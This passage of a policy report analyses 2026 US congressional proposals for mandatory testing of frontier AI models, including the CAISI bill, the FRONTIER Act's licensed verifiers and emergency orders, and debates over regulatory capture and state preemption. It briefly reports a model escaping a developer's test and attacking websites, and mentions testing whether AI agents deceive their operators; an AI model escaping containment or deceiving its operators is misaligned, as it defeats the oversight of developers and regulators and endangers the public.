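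NERC also knows whom it regulates, because power lines do not move and it keeps a register of the companies that must comply, which had grown to more than 1,800 by 2025. The developers of the largest closed models are also easy to identify, since there are only a handful. Open-weight models are much harder to regulate this way, because anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards. Thomas would require businesses that deploy these models to use only versions on a register of tested models and to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. This could work for a bank or a hospital but would do little to stop a criminal with a private copy.

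Utilities have a stronger shared interest in safety than AI developers do. When FirstEnergy failed, its neighbours' customers lost power within minutes. An AI company might suffer from a rival's accident if the public lost trust in the whole industry, but it might also gain the rival's customers. Thomas sees an advantage in this rivalry, since some developer will always want the rules enforced against another. But the rivalry could also lead companies to propose rules that mainly hurt their competitors. Peer pressure did not prevent the 2003 blackout, even though utilities had unusually good reasons to apply it, so it is unlikely to be enough for AI. Anderljung and colleagues also expected self-regulation alone to be insufficient for frontier models, though they noted that it often becomes the foundation for formal rules.

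Industry voting would also be riskier with so few AI developers. Two utilities have little chance of blocking a NERC standard. If five AI developers voted under a two-thirds rule, any two could block a standard, because the other three would have only 60% of the votes. Thomas avoids this by having technical staff write the rules and a board with an independent majority approve them. Academics and civil society groups could hold some of the independent seats, which would give them more influence than commenting on a NIST draft does.

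NERC's average of 21.7 months would be too slow for AI tests. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to customers by September. An AI body could keep its tests in an annex and revise them within weeks, but the supervisor would need enough experts to judge each revision before approving it.

Some of this could start without Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from competition law. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. Without a new law, a developer that did not need government contracts could still stay out, just as utilities could ignore NERC's standards before 2007.

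## Bills in the US Congress for mandatory testing

Congress made the electric grid's reliability rules compulsory in response to a blackout that cost billions of dollars. AI had no accident on that scale in 2026, but a series of smaller ones made proposals for regulating it more urgent. These range from a statute for CAISI to federal examiners inside AI companies. Congress had enacted none of them by early December, and any bill it does not pass before its current term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

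### The incidents behind the proposals

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. In a statement released by Representative Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an escape from a developer's test that week as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The breach weakened the case for rules that apply only once a model goes on sale, because the harm came from testing.

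In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, then pressed for a vote on their testing bill and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced a similar appeal in the House on 16 September. But Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

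The proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to the companies:

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who tests | What triggers a test | What follows from a bad result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI bill (H.R. 9363) | NIST, for voluntary use | CAISI | An agreement with the developer, or the model's public release | Nothing | Approved by a House committee in June |
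| Great American AI Act | Developers, in their own frameworks | Outside auditors | The calendar, twice a year | Fines for breaking the safety requirements | Draft, replaced in July by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Department sets minimums; developers and verifiers choose the methods | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The calendar, new evidence of risk or a Commerce order | Recommended fixes, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent | Introduced in July, no reported vote |
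| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Energy Department | Developing a model above the computing threshold | No automatic penalty, but refusing the test bars release | Introduced in 2025, no reported vote |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Undecided | Disputed | Undecided | The government could block the release | No published text by mid-September |
| Cantwell framework | NIST | Government and third parties | Testing is continuous | Undecided | Principles only |
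| November framework | NIST, national laboratories, and security and health agencies | Federal examiners inside the company | Review is continuous | Penalties described only for defence AI | Principles only |

### Putting CAISI into law

The CAISI bill would give the centre its own statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep testing voluntary and give the director no regulatory or enforcement authority.

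The centre could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections should make developers more willing to hand over an unreleased model. However, if testers found a serious danger in logs a developer supplied, a regulator might have to find it again from other evidence. The bill doesn't make clear whether the ban also covers the centre's own test results.

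An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to consult AI developers before publishing any standard. The substitute replaced this requirement with an instruction to seek views more widely, including from small businesses, academics and nonprofits, though the director would still decide whom to ask.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the most CAISI could receive in 2026 but only about a quarter of what its British counterpart seems to get. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but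 withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 on specially hired technical experts.

More money would let the centre run longer and harder tests, but it would not help if a company withheld its model, as Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 showed.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also have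 required audits twice a year.

The draft's three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models drew most of the criticism. House Democrats objected within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called such a ban a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill increases a developer's duties with its size:

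- A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year. It qualifies if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation, or IVO.

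The bill closes two gaps in the state laws. Its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to every frontier developer, including a start-up with no sales. It also makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, which California did not consider reportable.

### What an IVO would judge

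The annual auditor checks whether a developer kept its own promises, as in Illinois, while the IVO judges whether those promises are good enough. A developer with a vague framework could satisfy the auditor and still get a bad report from its IVO.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate, so there would be no single public test. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's market in private regulators, except that the government would license organisations to assess companies rather than to write all the rules companies must follow.

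The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of that disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

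If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The definition also lets large commercial benefits offset a risk to people who receive none of them.

An IVO would report at least every six months, and sooner if new evidence invalidated an earlier finding. It would send its full reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad one. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example to check an earlier result.

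The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommended fixes, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill penalises a developer that denies access or misses these steps, but it sets no specific penalty for leaving a model inadequately protected. The Under Secretary might be able to fill this gap by regulation. As the bill is written, though, a company could file every document on time, reject the main recommendation and keep selling the model.

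### Emergency orders

The exception is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which an IVO must report to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding it. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

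The developer would get a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. The June letter that led Anthropic to switch off its models included no comparable procedure. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could still try to use export controls by citing a different reason, such as access by foreign military intelligence.

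The bill also defines "imminent catastrophic risk" loosely, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A Secretary could therefore argue that a risk was present even if the disaster was years away. A court might well reject that reading because it would give the word "imminent" little effect, but Congress could settle the question more easily by rewriting the definition.

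### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act

Supporters of auditing mostly welcomed the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI audits, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it was the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

The new office may be too weak to run the scheme. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates an Under Secretary but authorises no general budget or special hiring powers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks and licensing. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticises the sponsors for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could report an incident confidentially but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

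The bill would also make IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for death or serious injury due to wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But each developer would choose and pay its IVO, which would tempt the IVO to be lenient, and the risk of losing its licence would have to deter it. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

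### Government testing and the power to block a release

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the government would do the testing itself. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join an Energy Department programme and hand over code, data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, so it would no longer benefit from avoiding the test. But the bill still sets no limit that a model must stay below, so a developer would only have to take part in the programme to release its model, whatever the test results.

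Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters based its report on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court.

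Developers would struggle to know in advance what this duty required, so the negotiators would need to decide who does the testing. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those negotiations. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presented six principles on 7 October. NIST would write the standards, testers inside and outside government would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. An aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether models help with biological weapons, while third parties might be better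 at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators.

That is a sensible division of work, but NIST's current drafts do not set pass marks, and getting standards through the international bodies takes years. Congress would have to tell NIST to set limits or give that decision to someone else. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal, and that the details would be worked out in negotiations.

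*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November without a named author or sponsor, proposes a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The scale draws on biosafety levels, which require stronger laboratory protections for more dangerous pathogens. Agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards for each.

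The analogy is useful but incomplete, because a laboratory usually knows which virus it is storing, whereas an AI developer has to test a model to learn what it can do. A low-budget test could assign a dangerous model to too low a level, and every safeguard based on that level would then be too weak.

The framework would also station federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, the examiners would not need the company's permission to stay. But the framework describes penalties only for companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and it gives no explicit power to stop a commercial release.

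### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with several of these features in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

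David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would change less for it than for some rivals. Compliance would also take up a smaller share of a larger company's spending. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be about 3% of AI spending for a company that just qualifies as large under the FRONTIER Act, but only 0.3% for one that just qualifies as very large.

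The charge is weaker against the most restrictive parts of Amodei's plan, because a power to block training and a compulsory wait would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Congress can also protect smaller developers with thresholds, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring only the largest companies to hire an IVO. Trump's own objection conflicts with the charge, since he asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

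A company's interest in a rule does not show whether the rule is good. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by keeping developers out of the final decision on limits, publishing the changes they propose and paying outsiders to take part. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and at least 17 other organisations asked the Senate for standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Their letter does not propose a particular test, so officials would still need technical help.

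### Delay and competition with China

Johnson argues that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and Trump says China will do nothing to stand in AI's way. A mandatory test takes engineers' time and can delay a useful product. If the American lead is short, a two-month delay could use up much of it, and foreign developers would not have to wait. The lost time is harder to justify while tests are still unreliable, because some of the delayed models would be harmless.

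This argument is stronger against long waits and broad powers to block models than against all testing. China already makes companies test public chatbots before launch, although mostly for forbidden content. A model that escaped and attacked American websites would also not make the US more competitive. Congress could limit the delay by giving testers a deadline, as long as a model was not approved automatically when its company was slow to grant access.

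Waiting for better tests before passing a law would delay mandatory testing further, because a new law would take time to have any effect. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, the licensing rules would be due that summer. Very large developers would have a further year after the first suitable IVO received its licence, so compulsory assessments would probably not start before the second half of 2028, and they would never start if no IVO qualified.

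### Should federal law override state laws?

A single national rule would spare developers from preparing similar reports for several states on different deadlines. Londono (2026) argues in the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law must override state rules because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors make a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. The argument has some force for catastrophic risk, since a cyberattack by a model tested in California could cause damage anywhere in the country.

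The three state laws share most of their wording, so the patchwork is less of a burden on frontier developers than the term implies. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In its letter, ARI asks Congress to set minimum rules and let states go further. A federal override might prevent measures like California's recent proposals for baseline standards and independent testing, and Congress would be slower to correct its own mistakes if states could not try stricter rules.

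The FRONTIER Act would override state law more narrowly than the June draft, but Trahan's summary gives no expiry date for the override. The act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing, verification or incident reporting, and targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

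Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit. If the override of state law took effect immediately, California's existing duties could lapse before the federal ones began. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement started, and by letting the override expire if the Commerce Department missed its deadlines.
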